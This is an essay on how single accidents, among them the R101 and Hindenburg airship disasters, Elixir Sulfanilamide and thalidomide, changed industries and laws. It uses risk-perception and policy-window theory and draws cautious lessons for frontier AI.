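# How single accidents have reshaped new technology industries, and what this implies for frontier AI

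## How one accident can change an industry

A single accident can change a whole industry, including firms that had no part in it. Airships, nuclear power, medicines, medical implants, gene therapy and self-driving cars each had an accident after which customers left, laws changed or investors pulled out. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the same in their field. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, for instance, warns that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and stall the technology, much as a public backlash "derailed" nuclear power.

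The number of deaths is a poor guide to which accidents change an industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died as a direct result, yet many accounts, including Poberejsky and Gex (2024), blame the accident for halting the growth of the American reactor fleet. That August, the Machhu-2 dam in Gujarat, India, collapsed during a rainstorm. *The rainstorm which caused the Morvi dam disaster in August 1979* (Dhar, Rakhecha and colleagues, 2009) describes a flood wave eight to ten metres high that submerged the town of Morvi. India's Central Water Commission puts the death toll at about 2,000, and a table from the Canadian Geotechnical Society gives a range of 1,800 to 25,000. The disaster led to little change. According to the case study *Machhu Dam II (Gujarat, India, 1979)*, the chief engineer refused to testify and the government disbanded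 its inquiry before it produced a report. By 1989 the dam had been rebuilt with a spillway more than four times as large, and it is still in use.

### Five channels

An accident changes an industry by changing what particular people are willing to do. Five groups matter most:

- Customers stop buying the product, or start asking for a safer version of it.
- Investors and insurers charge more for capital and cover, or withdraw them.
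- Suppliers refuse to sell to an industry that might draw them into lawsuits, as the chemical company DuPont did to makers of permanent medical implants.
- Regulators and courts impose new rules, halt operations or award damages.
- Engineers go to work on the danger that the accident exposed, as makers of CT scanners did after radiation overdoses at American hospitals.

The implant and scanner examples come from Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo. Invention slowed in implants but sped up in radiation safety. In theory, either can happen. According to VoxEU's *Risk-mitigating technologies*, a greater sense of danger may depress demand and research, or it may make safer designs worth inventing. Industries can also change without waiting for a government to act. The scanner makers redesigned their machines even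 though the US drug and device regulator found that they had broken no rules.

### Signal value

An accident can influence these people even if it kills no one. Some risk analysts tried to estimate social cost with a formula in which an accident that kills N people costs society N^a, where a is greater than one. One crash that kills a hundred people then counts for more than a hundred crashes that kill one person each. Three Mile Island killed no one, so the formula puts its cost at zero. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that no formula based on deaths alone would have predicted what followed that accident.

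Their explanation was that an accident also carries information about future trouble. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who developed the idea further in *Perception of risk* (1987), introduced the concept of signal value, the extent to which people see an accident as a sign of worse to come, regardless of the harm it caused.

The idea grew out of surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the danger can be controlled and how well science understands it. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so statistical analysis can reduce them to two main factors, which are dread and how unfamiliar or poorly understood the risk seems. Both factors raise signal value.

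Unfamiliarity matters because people learn more about the risk from each accident. Railway passengers know roughly how often trains crash, so they learn little about next year's risk from one more crash. Suppose instead that the engineers of a new technology promise one serious failure in 10,000 years of operation, and a failure comes after 300. If they were right, the chance of a failure that early was about 3%. An observer could blame bad luck, but will more likely conclude that the engineers do not understand their machine. Dread matters because people also consider how much harm the next failure could do. If they doubt the safety of a reactor, they worry about poisoned land and harm to later generations, rather than the broken legs they might fear from a ladder.

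Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople's estimates of a hazard's yearly deaths are somewhat similar to the technical estimates, so public ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain all of this. When asked about "risk", the same people also consider the potential for catastrophe, while experts judge it mostly by deaths. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the more strictly people want the government to regulate it.

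How far alarm spreads seems to depend on how closely other products resemble the one involved. Slovic and colleagues cite Johnson and Tversky's observation that the poisoning of Tylenol, a painkiller, made people afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of food, which a poisoner could reach just as easily. A blameless firm can therefore suffer for a competitor's accident if its product looks similar enough. Douglas and Wildavsky objected that the survey method studies individual minds and leaves out the social processes that settle which dangers a society fears. A questionnaire indeed cannot show how a newspaper campaign or a lobby turns one accident into a symbol.

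### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have a theory of how public alarm leads to new laws. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. Kingdon applied the term to disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. In Birkland's definition, the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time (reproduced in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021).

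Each condition excludes some events. In 1975 the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China failed and killed 171,000 people by the Canadian Geotechnical Society's count, but the public could not react to the death toll because the Chinese government kept it secret until 2005. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event, while DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues argue that it does not fit the definition because it spread over months and across the world and experts had expected something like it. The definition includes near misses, which reveal a serious danger but do little lasting harm, because it counts possible future harm as well as actual harm.

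A focusing event draws politicians' attention to a problem. Kingdon argued that a new law needs this attention, a workable proposal, and political will, meaning officials with both a motive and an opportunity to adopt the proposal. He called the three "streams" because each runs independently most of the time. He called the brief period when they meet a "policy window", during which a stalled law or rule can pass.

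Preparation matters so much because public attention can shift within days, while a proposal may need years of drafting, costing and bargaining before experts and legislators can accept it. Advocates therefore prepare their proposals in advance and, in Kingdon's phrase, "lie in wait" for a problem to attach them to. Cairney and Zahariadis observe in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that most policy windows still close before anyone uses them.

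The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, opening a window that Congress used. By Birkland's account, oil spill legislation had been stuck there for fourteen years. Television showed oiled wildlife to the whole country, and the Oil Pollution Act passed in 1990. By contrast, American mass shootings open windows that go unused, because there are proposals for stricter gun laws but not the political will to pass them. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* reports that support for stricter gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a shooting, but that public interest generally fades within a month.

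Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes how opponents of a law can also delay it until the first alarm has passed and the debate has turned to what the remedy will cost. Even a proposal that reaches the agenda may fail at the vote, so some later researchers distinguish an "agenda window" from a "decision window", as Signé (2026) reports in a review, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. The outcome depends heavily on whether the cause of the event is clear and whether organised groups are ready to press the issue.

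A more basic doubt is whether single accidents have much power to cause change. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods in which one-off events tended not to create opportunities for policy change at all, and change came only as experience with the problem accumulated. Birkland himself concludes that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create new policies by themselves. If so, much of the change that follows an accident was already on its way, and a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate the accident's effect.

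### Telling cause from coincidence

One way to judge how much an accident changed an industry is to look at where the industry was already heading. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found, for example, that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Another way is to compare the industry with one that faced the same economy but not the accident. If both declined equally, the accident probably explains little of the decline.

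The last kind of evidence is the timing of decisions. If a company cancelled a project in May, an accident in June cannot have been the cause. When a decision came after the accident, the reasons people gave at the time can help show whether the accident caused it. For example, polymer suppliers that refused to sell to implant makers said their main reason was fear of lawsuits. Such statements need some caution, because managers can use an accident as a respectable excuse to drop a project that was already losing money.

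Economists combine the prior trend and the comparison industry in a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the affected field with the change in a similar field that the accident left alone. Take patents as a measure of invention, with invented figures:

| | Before the accident | After the accident | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Similar field | 100 | 110 | +10 |

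The affected field lost 30 patents, and it is tempting to call that the effect. But the similar field grew by 10 over the same period, so without the accident the affected field would presumably have reached 110 as well. It reached 70. The estimated effect is therefore −30 − (+10) = −40. In general terms:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (similar after − similar before)

The correction can also make the estimated effect smaller. If the similar field had fallen to 80, the estimate would be −30 − (−20) = −10, and most of the decline would have had nothing to do with the accident. Percentage losses are also measured against the expected level. In the original example, a loss of 40 from an expected 110 is about 36%, although the raw count fell by only 30%. Galasso and Luo report that patents on medical implants ended up about 35% lower than if they had kept pace with patents on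 other medical devices.

The comparison depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both fields would have changed by the same amount without the accident. As *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe how the affected field would have changed without the accident. Instead, they check whether the two fields changed in similar ways in earlier years. If they did so for a decade before the accident, it is more plausible that they would have continued to, though something else may have affected one of them at the same time as the accident. Galasso and Luo, for instance, had to consider whether stricter regulation of implants in the same years could explain the decline.

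Signal value makes it harder to choose a comparison field. A field that closely resembles the affected one is a better comparison, but the alarm is also more likely to have reached it. If fear spread to the similar field in the table, and that field would otherwise have grown to 120, the true effect on the affected field is −50 and the method understates it. If inventors instead moved from the affected field to the similar one and account for all of its growth, the true effect is −30 and the method overstates it.

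### The selection problem

None of these methods corrects for how accidents become famous. People remember Three Mile Island because they believe something changed after it, while few people outside India remember the Machhu dam. Anyone who studies only well-known accidents will conclude that accidents usually transform industries, because the sample leaves out those that changed nothing.

The distortion can be large. If five of 100 serious accidents in new industries change their industry, and historians remember four of those five but only one of the other 95, then 80% of the remembered accidents changed an industry, compared with 5% of all the accidents.

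The term "focusing event" can hide the same error. If an analyst calls an event "focusing" only after it has changed something, then focusing events bring change by definition. Birkland therefore speaks of *potential* focusing events, and concedes that nobody can tell how much attention an event will command until its effects appear. Birkland's early work looked for effects in the two years after an event, a period too short to catch slower ones.

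The history of one accident can show how it changed an industry. To learn how often accidents do this, a researcher can't rely on a set of famous ones and has to choose the accidents before looking at their consequences, so that the sample includes the many that had none.

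## The airship disasters of 1930 and 1937

The airship is the best-known example of a technology supposedly killed by a single accident. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, used it in February 2026 to warn about artificial intelligence. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports his view that the burning of the German airship Hindenburg in 1937 destroyed interest in airships worldwide, and that "it was a dead technology from that point on". Wooldridge thought a deadly software update to self-driving cars, for example, might do the same to AI. That month he also gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised".

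The Hindenburg burned in the spring of 1937. Britain had given up airships more than five years earlier, after a crash that killed more people, and the US Navy had lost its two newest large airships, one of them with twice as many deaths as the Hindenburg. Only Germany still carried passengers by airship, and it finished another one after the fire. This history counts against Wooldridge's account, which implies that several countries were building airships that spring and stopped because of the fire.

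### Why airships looked like the better bet

A large airship of the period had a metal frame under a fabric cover, with a row of gas bags inside. The bags held hydrogen or helium, which are lighter than air, so the airship needed its engines only to move, not to stay up. This was an advantage in the 1920s, when aeroplane engines often failed. According to *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015), aeroplanes of the time had a range of 300 to 500 miles and flew only by day, so all ocean travel went by ship.

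By the end of 1929, airships had a far better record of crossing the Atlantic than aeroplanes. Gratton (2014), in *Flight Testing the Titanic*, counts 239 people who had crossed by airship, with no failed attempts. Aeroplane crews had made 27 attempts, of which 16 failed, killing 21 people.

These figures make airships look somewhat safer than they were, because they leave out accidents on other routes. Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy, a member of Parliament, read a list of those accidents to the House of Commons in 1931, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record. The British R38 had broken up over the Humber in 1921, killing 44 people. The French Dixmude was lost in 1923 with all 53 of its crew, and 14 men died when the American Shenandoah broke apart in 1925. Kenworthy also listed several British airships that the government had scrapped after a few flights, at a cost of up to £350,000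 each.

Even so, the British government had some reason to prefer airships, because it had an empire to connect. In 1924 the Cabinet approved a scheme to build two, each larger than any before. A subsidiary of the engineering company Vickers would build R100, and the Air Ministry would build R101 at its works at Cardington, near Bedford. The planners had allowed for an accident. Sir Samuel Hoare, then air minister, explained in 1926 that with two ships "a purely accidental failure of one ship should not terminate the whole programme".

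### R101

R101 was too heavy. Its designers had expected the gas to lift 150 tons and the ship to weigh 90, leaving 60 tons for everything else. When they filled the bags and weighed the ship, the gas lifted 148 tons and the ship weighed 113, which left 35 tons. The first stage of the planned flight to India, as far as Egypt, needed 25 tons of fuel, so only 10 tons remained for the crew, passengers, water, ballast and stores.

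The engineers removed what weight they could and let out the gasbags to hold more hydrogen. Then they cut the airship in two and added a section that held another 500,000 cubic feet of gas. They finished only days before the flight to India. Gratton reports that the bags rubbed against the frame and leaked, and that even in its final form the ship lost 20,000 to 30,000 cubic feet of hydrogen a day.

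The ship had changed so much that it needed thorough testing. Its captain, Flight Lieutenant Irwin, planned a 24-hour flight with long periods at high speed, followed by a full inspection of the structure. The test on 1 October 1930 lasted under 17 hours, and no inspection followed. The management wanted to leave for India at once, and Irwin secured only one day's delay for the crew to prepare and rest.

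Lord Thomson, the air minister and the scheme's chief sponsor, wanted to reach India and return to London in time for a conference of the Empire's governments. He was a close friend of the Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, and was in line to become Viceroy of India. In 1929 he had promised that nobody would press the engineers to make a long flight before they were ready. Gratton finds that several people at Cardington had serious doubts about the flight, but that each level of management softened those doubts before passing them up, so Thomson heard only mild concern.

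How much the deadline mattered is uncertain. Major Church, a member of Parliament, knew both the designer, Colonel Richmond, and the senior airship officer, Major Scott. He said that they had needed no pressure and had been "wildly keen" to go. Church thought they were overconfident, and perhaps stung by attacks in the press. Hoare put some of the blame on Parliament, where members had demanded quick results for years.

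R101 left Cardington on the evening of 4 October with Thomson aboard. Forecasters expected winds of 20 to 30 knots over northern France, but the ship met about 50. Soon after two in the morning it sank nose-first into the ground near Beauvais. The impact was slow, and Gratton thinks everyone probably survived it. The hydrogen then caught fire, and 48 of the 54 people aboard died.

Wooldridge, quoted by Landymore, worries that AI is a promising technology with too little testing and "unbearable" commercial pressure behind it. That description fits R101 much better than the Hindenburg, although the pressure on R101 was political. The Hindenburg had carried passengers across the Atlantic for a full season before it burned.

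MacDonald asked Sir John Simon, a leading lawyer and politician, to investigate. Simon worked with Lieutenant-Colonel Moore-Brabazon, an experienced airman, and Professor Inglis, a Cambridge engineer. They concluded that the ship had lost gas from its front and become too heavy to stay up. They called airship travel experimental and left others to decide whether the experiment should go on.

### The debate of May 1931

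Parliament took up that decision on 14 May 1931, seven months after the crash. MacDonald told the House that airships had "neither proved a failure nor achieved an assured success". He described three options:

- Britain could continue the 1924 programme and build new airships. MacDonald expected nobody to support this, and gave no price.
- It could give up airships and keep only an office to collect information from abroad, for about £20,000 a year.
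- It could build nothing new, but repair R100, use it for short experimental flights and keep a small trained staff at Cardington. This would cost £120,000 in the first year, £130,000 in the second and at most £140,000 a year after that.

The May Committee on public spending had already advised the government to give up airships, but MacDonald recommended keeping R100 and the staff. He explained that closure would save about £100,000 a year, or £80,000 to £90,000 after the cost of supporting workers who lost their jobs.

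His main argument was that Britain could lose its airship expertise. Nearly all the government's leading airship experts had died in R101, and if the survivors also left, a later government that wanted airships would have to start from nothing. Even riveting the frame was specialised work that a shipyard riveter could not simply take over. Britain had already made this mistake after the R38 disaster of 1921, when it stopped research and let its staff go, then had to find them again when it resumed.

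Hoare, speaking for the Conservatives, supported the plan. Simon, a Liberal, also supported it, though much of his speech was about the airship's weaknesses. Even an airship as big as an ocean liner could carry a useful load of only 35 tons. The wind can also blow as fast as an airship flies, whereas a ship at sea can outrun any tide. One British airship had run its engines for eight hours while a gale carried it backwards.

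Simon also explained why designers kept asking for larger ships. Doubling an airship's length, width and height makes its surface four times as large but its volume, and so its lift, eight times as large. A bigger airship can therefore carry more for its size, but it also needs bigger sheds and masts and a larger investment in a single machine. Britain had spent about £2.4 million on airships since 1920 and had two large ones, so a single crash destroyed half the fleet.

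The clearest opponent was Sir William Brass, who had flown in R101. He admitted to feeling far from comfortable inside all that hydrogen, but his main argument was about performance. He said aeroplanes had advanced enormously since 1910, while airships had hardly improved as a way of carrying people. An airship that took off full of gas and climbed to 15,000 feet would lose half of it, because air pressure there is about half that at the ground. Brass wanted to sell R100 to the United States, which had helium.

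Sir Philip Sassoon, a former deputy to the air minister, wanted to keep the airship R100 but spend any other money on flying boats, aeroplanes that land on water. He argued that the country could buy several for the price of one airship, so it would not have to stake everything on a single experiment. He also thought the flying boat's remaining problems were much closer to being solved than the airship's.

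The House accepted the government's plan and chose to continue with airships on a much smaller scale. It did so even though members had Simon's report, had lost friends and colleagues in the fire, and had a respectable reason to stop from a spending committee. This suggests that the loss of R101 alone was not enough to end British airships.

### The financial crisis

The plan lasted four months. In August 1931 a run on the pound broke up MacDonald's Labour government, and MacDonald formed a new one with Conservatives and Liberals to balance the budget. On 11 September, according to Hansard (1931), he told the House that the government would have to reverse the decision on Cardington, "very much to our regret". It would now spend £20,000 a year on airships, save £110,000 and dispose of R100.

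The same package also cut unemployment benefits and the pay of teachers and police officers. It was meant to save £70 million, and the airship saving accounted for less than 0.17 per cent of that.

By November the Air Ministry had sold R100 for scrap. Sassoon, who had returned to the ministry, put its original cost at £363,000 (Hansard, 1931). The Spectator's *The End of the Airship* (1931) reported that people had regarded R100 with "evident suspicion" since R101 crashed, but said R100 was scrapped to save money.

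Members of Parliament argued the following year about why the airship programme had been cut (Hansard, *Airship Development*). Wellwood Johnston, who wanted research to resume, attributed the smaller programme of May 1931 mostly to the disaster and the further cut in September to the need for economy. He thought neither alone would have stopped so much of the work. Sassoon replied that the policy was "entirely due to the financial stringency". He said the government would have closed the programme immediately if the disaster had been the reason.

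The timing supports Sassoon's account of the September decision, but he was speaking for a ministry that still hoped to return to airships, so he had a motive to blame money rather than the airships themselves. The scrapping of R100 is also hard to explain by cost alone. Sassoon had told the House that preserving its frame would cost about £1,000 a year in labour and materials, excluding the shed and other overheads (Hansard, 1931). In 1932 he replied that after two years the metal would have been too corroded for long flights.

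Spending gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. Hansard (1931) records spending of £2,410,000 from 1920 to March 1931. Almost all of it went on the programme that began in 1924, which averaged about £340,000 a year. The May plan would have cost around £130,000 a year, and the September plan cost £20,000. So about two thirds of the fall in spending came with the decision that followed the crash, and one third with the financial crisis.

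That probably overstates the effect of the crash. Both airships had already been built, so spending would have dropped anyway unless the government ordered larger ones, and ministers were already worried about money in May. But the crash killed the people most likely to have defended the programme in September. Davison thinks that without Thomson's backing the scheme would certainly have faced cuts as the recession approached. Moore-Brabazon told the House in 1932 that most of the airship's great friends had died in the crash.

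Moore-Brabazon had been an airship enthusiast, but sitting on the inquiry badly shook his confidence. He doubted that anyone could now find 100 passengers for an airship full of hydrogen. He said the most important thing to keep in the air for the next few years was "the pound, not the airship".

Britain never built another large rigid airship after R101. Cardington employed 860 people when the airship crashed and 71 by the time of that debate. In April 1933 Sassoon described the policy as a "watching brief" and put its cost for 1932 at about £10,000 (Hansard, 1933).

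### The Akron and the Hindenburg

Moore-Brabazon was wrong about the passengers, since the R101 fire did not permanently frighten travellers away from hydrogen airships. In 1936 the hydrogen-filled Hindenburg made ten round trips between Germany and the United States and carried about 1,000 people. According to a magazine article of the time, reproduced in ZRS the Movie's *The Zeppelin Reborn*, the ship was the first of its kind to make a profit, but this is weak evidence because the German government also paid for the Hindenburg and used it as propaganda.

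The Americans had helium, which does not burn, and British politicians envied them for it. In the 1931 debate MacDonald mentioned a new American airship of 6.5 million cubic feet, the USS Akron, that would use the gas. Helium did not protect the Akron from the weather, and on the night of 3 April 1933 it went down in a storm off New Jersey. Of the 76 men aboard, 73 died, most of them in cold water with no life jackets. Its sister ship, the Macon, was lost off California in 1935 with two deaths, and the US Navy built no more rigid airships.

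The Hindenburg disaster killed fewer people than the R101 crash of 1930. The ship caught fire on 6 May 1937 as it came in to land at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and burned in about half a minute. The usual explanation is that a spark lit leaking hydrogen. Of the 97 people aboard, 62 survived. The fire killed 13 passengers, 22 crew members and a man on the ground.

Newsreel cameramen who had come to film the Hindenburg's landing filmed the fire. Herbert Morrison, a radio reporter from Chicago, was recording a description of the arrival on disc and broke down as he watched. Listeners heard the recording the next day. Nobody filmed the loss of the airship Akron, which sank at night, far from shore, with a naval crew.

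That difference probably explains much of why people remember the Hindenburg and not the Akron. The Lakehurst fire taught engineers little, because the danger was public knowledge by 1931, when Sassoon said that no airship lifted by hydrogen could be safe. But the pictures gave the accident a high signal value for the public, since anyone who saw them could imagine being a passenger on the next flight.

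After the Hindenburg fire, the Germans stopped carrying passengers on their older airship, the Graf Zeppelin, which had flown more than a million miles without injuring a passenger. But they kept building the Hindenburg's sister ship, LZ 130, and changed its design to use helium, a safer gas. They also planned a still larger airship, LZ 131, for 1939.

### The helium decision

The United States had nearly all the world's usable helium. A 1927 law effectively banned its export, which is why German airships flew on hydrogen, according to Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025).

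After the fire, the US government at first moved to help, and Congress changed the law in 1937 to allow helium exports under licence. In a letter signed first by Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, he, Hull and other cabinet members described sharing surplus helium as "the duty of this country as a good neighbor", provided that nobody could use it for war. They cited the safety of airship passengers as one reason.

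A German steamer delivered containers to Texas that September, and the American government granted an export licence on 8 February 1938. The Dominion's *Export of Helium* (1938) reports that contract talks then stalled because the two sides could not agree on wording that would definitely rule out military use. The Northern Advocate's *Germany Asks U.S. About Helium* (1938) gives the planned sale as 18 million cubic feet, enough to fill an airship of the Hindenburg's size about two and a half times.

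After Germany annexed Austria on 12 March, Ickes refused to approve the sale. *1938 Helium Controversy* (2018) notes that President Roosevelt and the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, both wanted it to go ahead, but that the Solicitor General ruled in Ickes's favour. The law required all six members of a board to agree. The Press Association's *Helium Gas* reported from Washington in May that the other five had told Roosevelt the amount of helium was too small to matter militarily. Roosevelt concluded that he had no power to overrule Ickes.

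Hugo Eckener, the head of the Zeppelin company, said he did not see how the passenger service could continue. LZ 130 began flying in September 1938, filled with hydrogen after all, but it never entered passenger service. The German government scrapped it in 1940 and used the metal for warplanes.

The fire and Ickes's refusal to supply helium together ended the German airship service. The Zeppelin company had sold tickets without American helium before the fire, but it now needed helium to carry passengers again, and a single cabinet member could deny it. Ickes refused because of Germany's conduct in Europe, which was unrelated to the fire at Lakehurst.

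### The flying boats

On 28 June 1939 the American airline Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in a flying boat, the Boeing 314. This is how it compared with the Hindenburg:

| | Hindenburg | Boeing 314 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | about 76 mph | about 180 mph |
| Atlantic crossing | two to three days | about a day, New York to Lisbon |
| Passengers | 50 in 1936, 72 in 1937 | 74 seats, or beds for about half as many |
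| One-way fare | $400 in 1936, $450 in 1937 | $375 |
| Crew | about 40 | about 11 |

The Hindenburg was more comfortable than the flying boat, with cabins, a dining room and space to walk about. It could cross the Atlantic without stopping, while the flying boat had to refuel in the Azores. On an overnight crossing the flying boat carried only about half the airship's load, but it could make two or more crossings in the time the airship took to make one. It also needed only a quarter of the crew and did not require a shed several hundred yards long at each end of the route. Fares were similar, so the airship had no price advantage.

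Pan American ordered its first six Boeing 314 flying boats in July 1936, ten months before the Hindenburg burned, so the fire was not why it chose flying boats. By that October, its older flying boats were already carrying passengers across the Pacific. Landymore's remark that commercial aeroplanes "hadn't really taken off yet" in 1937 is wrong by some years. Commercial aeroplanes had not yet carried passengers across the North Atlantic, but that was almost the only long route on which airships still led.

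War broke out ten weeks after the Boeing service began. Davison argues that the war settled the matter, because it forced governments to develop larger aeroplanes and build long paved runways for them. After the war, land aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic in less than a day, and the flying boats soon disappeared as well.

### How much each cause explains

Britain, France, the United States and Germany all flew large airships and all had disasters, so nobody can estimate the effect of these accidents by comparing countries that had one with countries that didn't. The best evidence is that similar accidents had different results at different times. The loss of R38 in 1921, which killed 44 people, helped to stop Britain's airship programme for three years. The government then restarted it because no aeroplane could do the job. It might well have done the same after the R101 crash, once the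 economy recovered, but by then Imperial Airways was ordering flying boats for the routes to Africa and India.

The aeroplane is therefore the main reason that airships never came back. The accidents better explain when each country stopped. In Britain, the R101 crash halted the building of new airships and killed the people who knew how to build them, and the financial crisis ended the small programme that Parliament had tried to save. In Germany, the Hindenburg fire stopped passenger flights, and American politics prevented their return. If the Hindenburg had landed safely, German airships could probably have carried passengers for about two more years, until the war grounded them in September 1939. It is hard to see who would have bought new ones after the war.

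Wooldridge attributes all of this to one fire. The airship's history supports a narrower warning: an accident can end a technology that already has a strong rival and whose money and expertise are concentrated in a few machines. AI fits this description poorly at present, because it has no obvious rival that could take over its work, and a disaster caused by an AI system would be very unlikely to kill most of the people who know how to build one. R101 is the more useful comparison for AI companies, because its engineers knew which tests it still needed and flew without doing them.

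## Two poisonings that rewrote American drug law

In the autumn of 1937 about 100 Americans died from a medicine that its maker had legally sold without testing it for toxicity. Eight months later Congress banned such sales by passing a bill that had been stalled since 1933. In 1962, after a sedative had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress rewrote the law again, also using a bill that was already pending.

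### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had safely treated streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide tablets and powder for some time. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted the drug as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The firm's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments.

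Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Medical journals had already reported that it was toxic, and a few simple tests on animals would have shown this. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the death toll at 71 adults and 34 children. Many of the children had only had sore throats.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search. They went through thousands of sales slips and tracked down the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas officials jailed him. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle on a fresh grave, where the family had left it by custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made.

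The FDA had a weak legal basis for seizing the drug. A 1906 law let it act against a drug with a false label, but not against one simply because it was poisonous. "Elixir" properly means a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency could seize it as misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have taken it off the shelves.

### The bill that was waiting

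Officials had known for years that the 1906 law was too weak. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, set up a group to write a new one, and Senator Royal Copeland, a physician from New York, introduced the group's bill that June. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history of the bill by David Cavers, a law professor in the group, describes five years of bargaining in committee rooms.

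The makers of branded medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied hard to keep the FDA from taking over food and drug advertisements. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on those poisons. By June 1936 both houses had passed a version of the bill, but it died when the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House had not acted on it when the elixir went on sale in September.

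Under any of these versions, the deaths might still have happened, because the FDA could have seized a drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed only after it went on sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected people far better, but that Congress would never have passed one.

The deaths changed this for new drugs. That autumn Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep a new drug off the market until the government had found it "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, and a House committee put it into the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Most of the act took effect a year later, but the rule on new drugs applied at once.

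Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the government:

- full reports of its safety tests
- a list of the ingredients and a statement of the drug's composition
- a description of how it would make the drug and control its quality
- samples of the drug and of its labelling

The government could block a drug if the tests were inadequate or failed to show it was safe. If the government did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling, though officials could extend that period to 180 days. The company did not have to prove the drug worked. The company could give an unapproved drug to qualified experts for experiments, an exemption that later proved very wide.

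### How far the deaths decided the vote

According to the FDA's official history, *Part II*, the public outcry reshaped the rules on drugs and drove the bill through Congress. Carpenter and Sin's study of the 1938 Act, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), sets out the general theory behind such accounts. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. Carpenter and Sin note that this narrative is now almost a commonplace among scholars.

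Cavers's history fits the theory only in part. He seldom saw reason to doubt that some new law would pass, with or without a disaster. He also thought the public knew almost nothing about the bill. By his count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress. People could have been horrified by the elixir, which newspapers and radio stations had covered widely, without knowing that a bill existed, but in that case they were not pressing Congress to pass it.

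The bill's opponents kept fighting after the deaths. In early 1938 they succeeded in keeping the regulation of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. The apple growers then persuaded a House committee to give the courts more power over the FDA's rules. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote that it would be better to keep the old law than to pass the bill with that provision. The House passed the bill anyway, and only a final compromise with the Senate softened the provision.

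The deaths probably sped up the Act's passage, since the House had not acted on the bill throughout 1937, but their clearest effect was on its contents. Cavers, who helped write the law and had no need to exaggerate the accident's role, calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for the rule on new drugs. The Senate passed Copeland's version of that rule without debate, although it went further than what the drafters had dared to propose in 1933.

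Other medicines had done serious harm without having this effect. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded the public that another new drug, dinitrophenol, was still killing and blinding people years after it went on sale. That harm built up gradually, whereas the elixir killed its victims within a few weeks, in 15 states. All of them had taken one product from one company, so the cause was clear.

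### Thalidomide

The most famous test of the rule on new drugs came in the early 1960s, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, blocked it because she thought the testing inadequate. Doctors in Germany and Australia then linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant.

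Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that the exemption for experiments still allowed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to reach 1,200 American doctors. They gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, including 624 they reported as pregnant, and did not have to tell any of them that it was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

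Kelsey had used the power that Congress created after the elixir, and the drug never went on general sale. This could be taken as evidence that the 1938 Act worked, but Seidman points out that the country had depended on luck and one official's unusual courage. For Americans thalidomide was close to a near miss, and its signal value was high because a less stubborn reviewer might have approved it.

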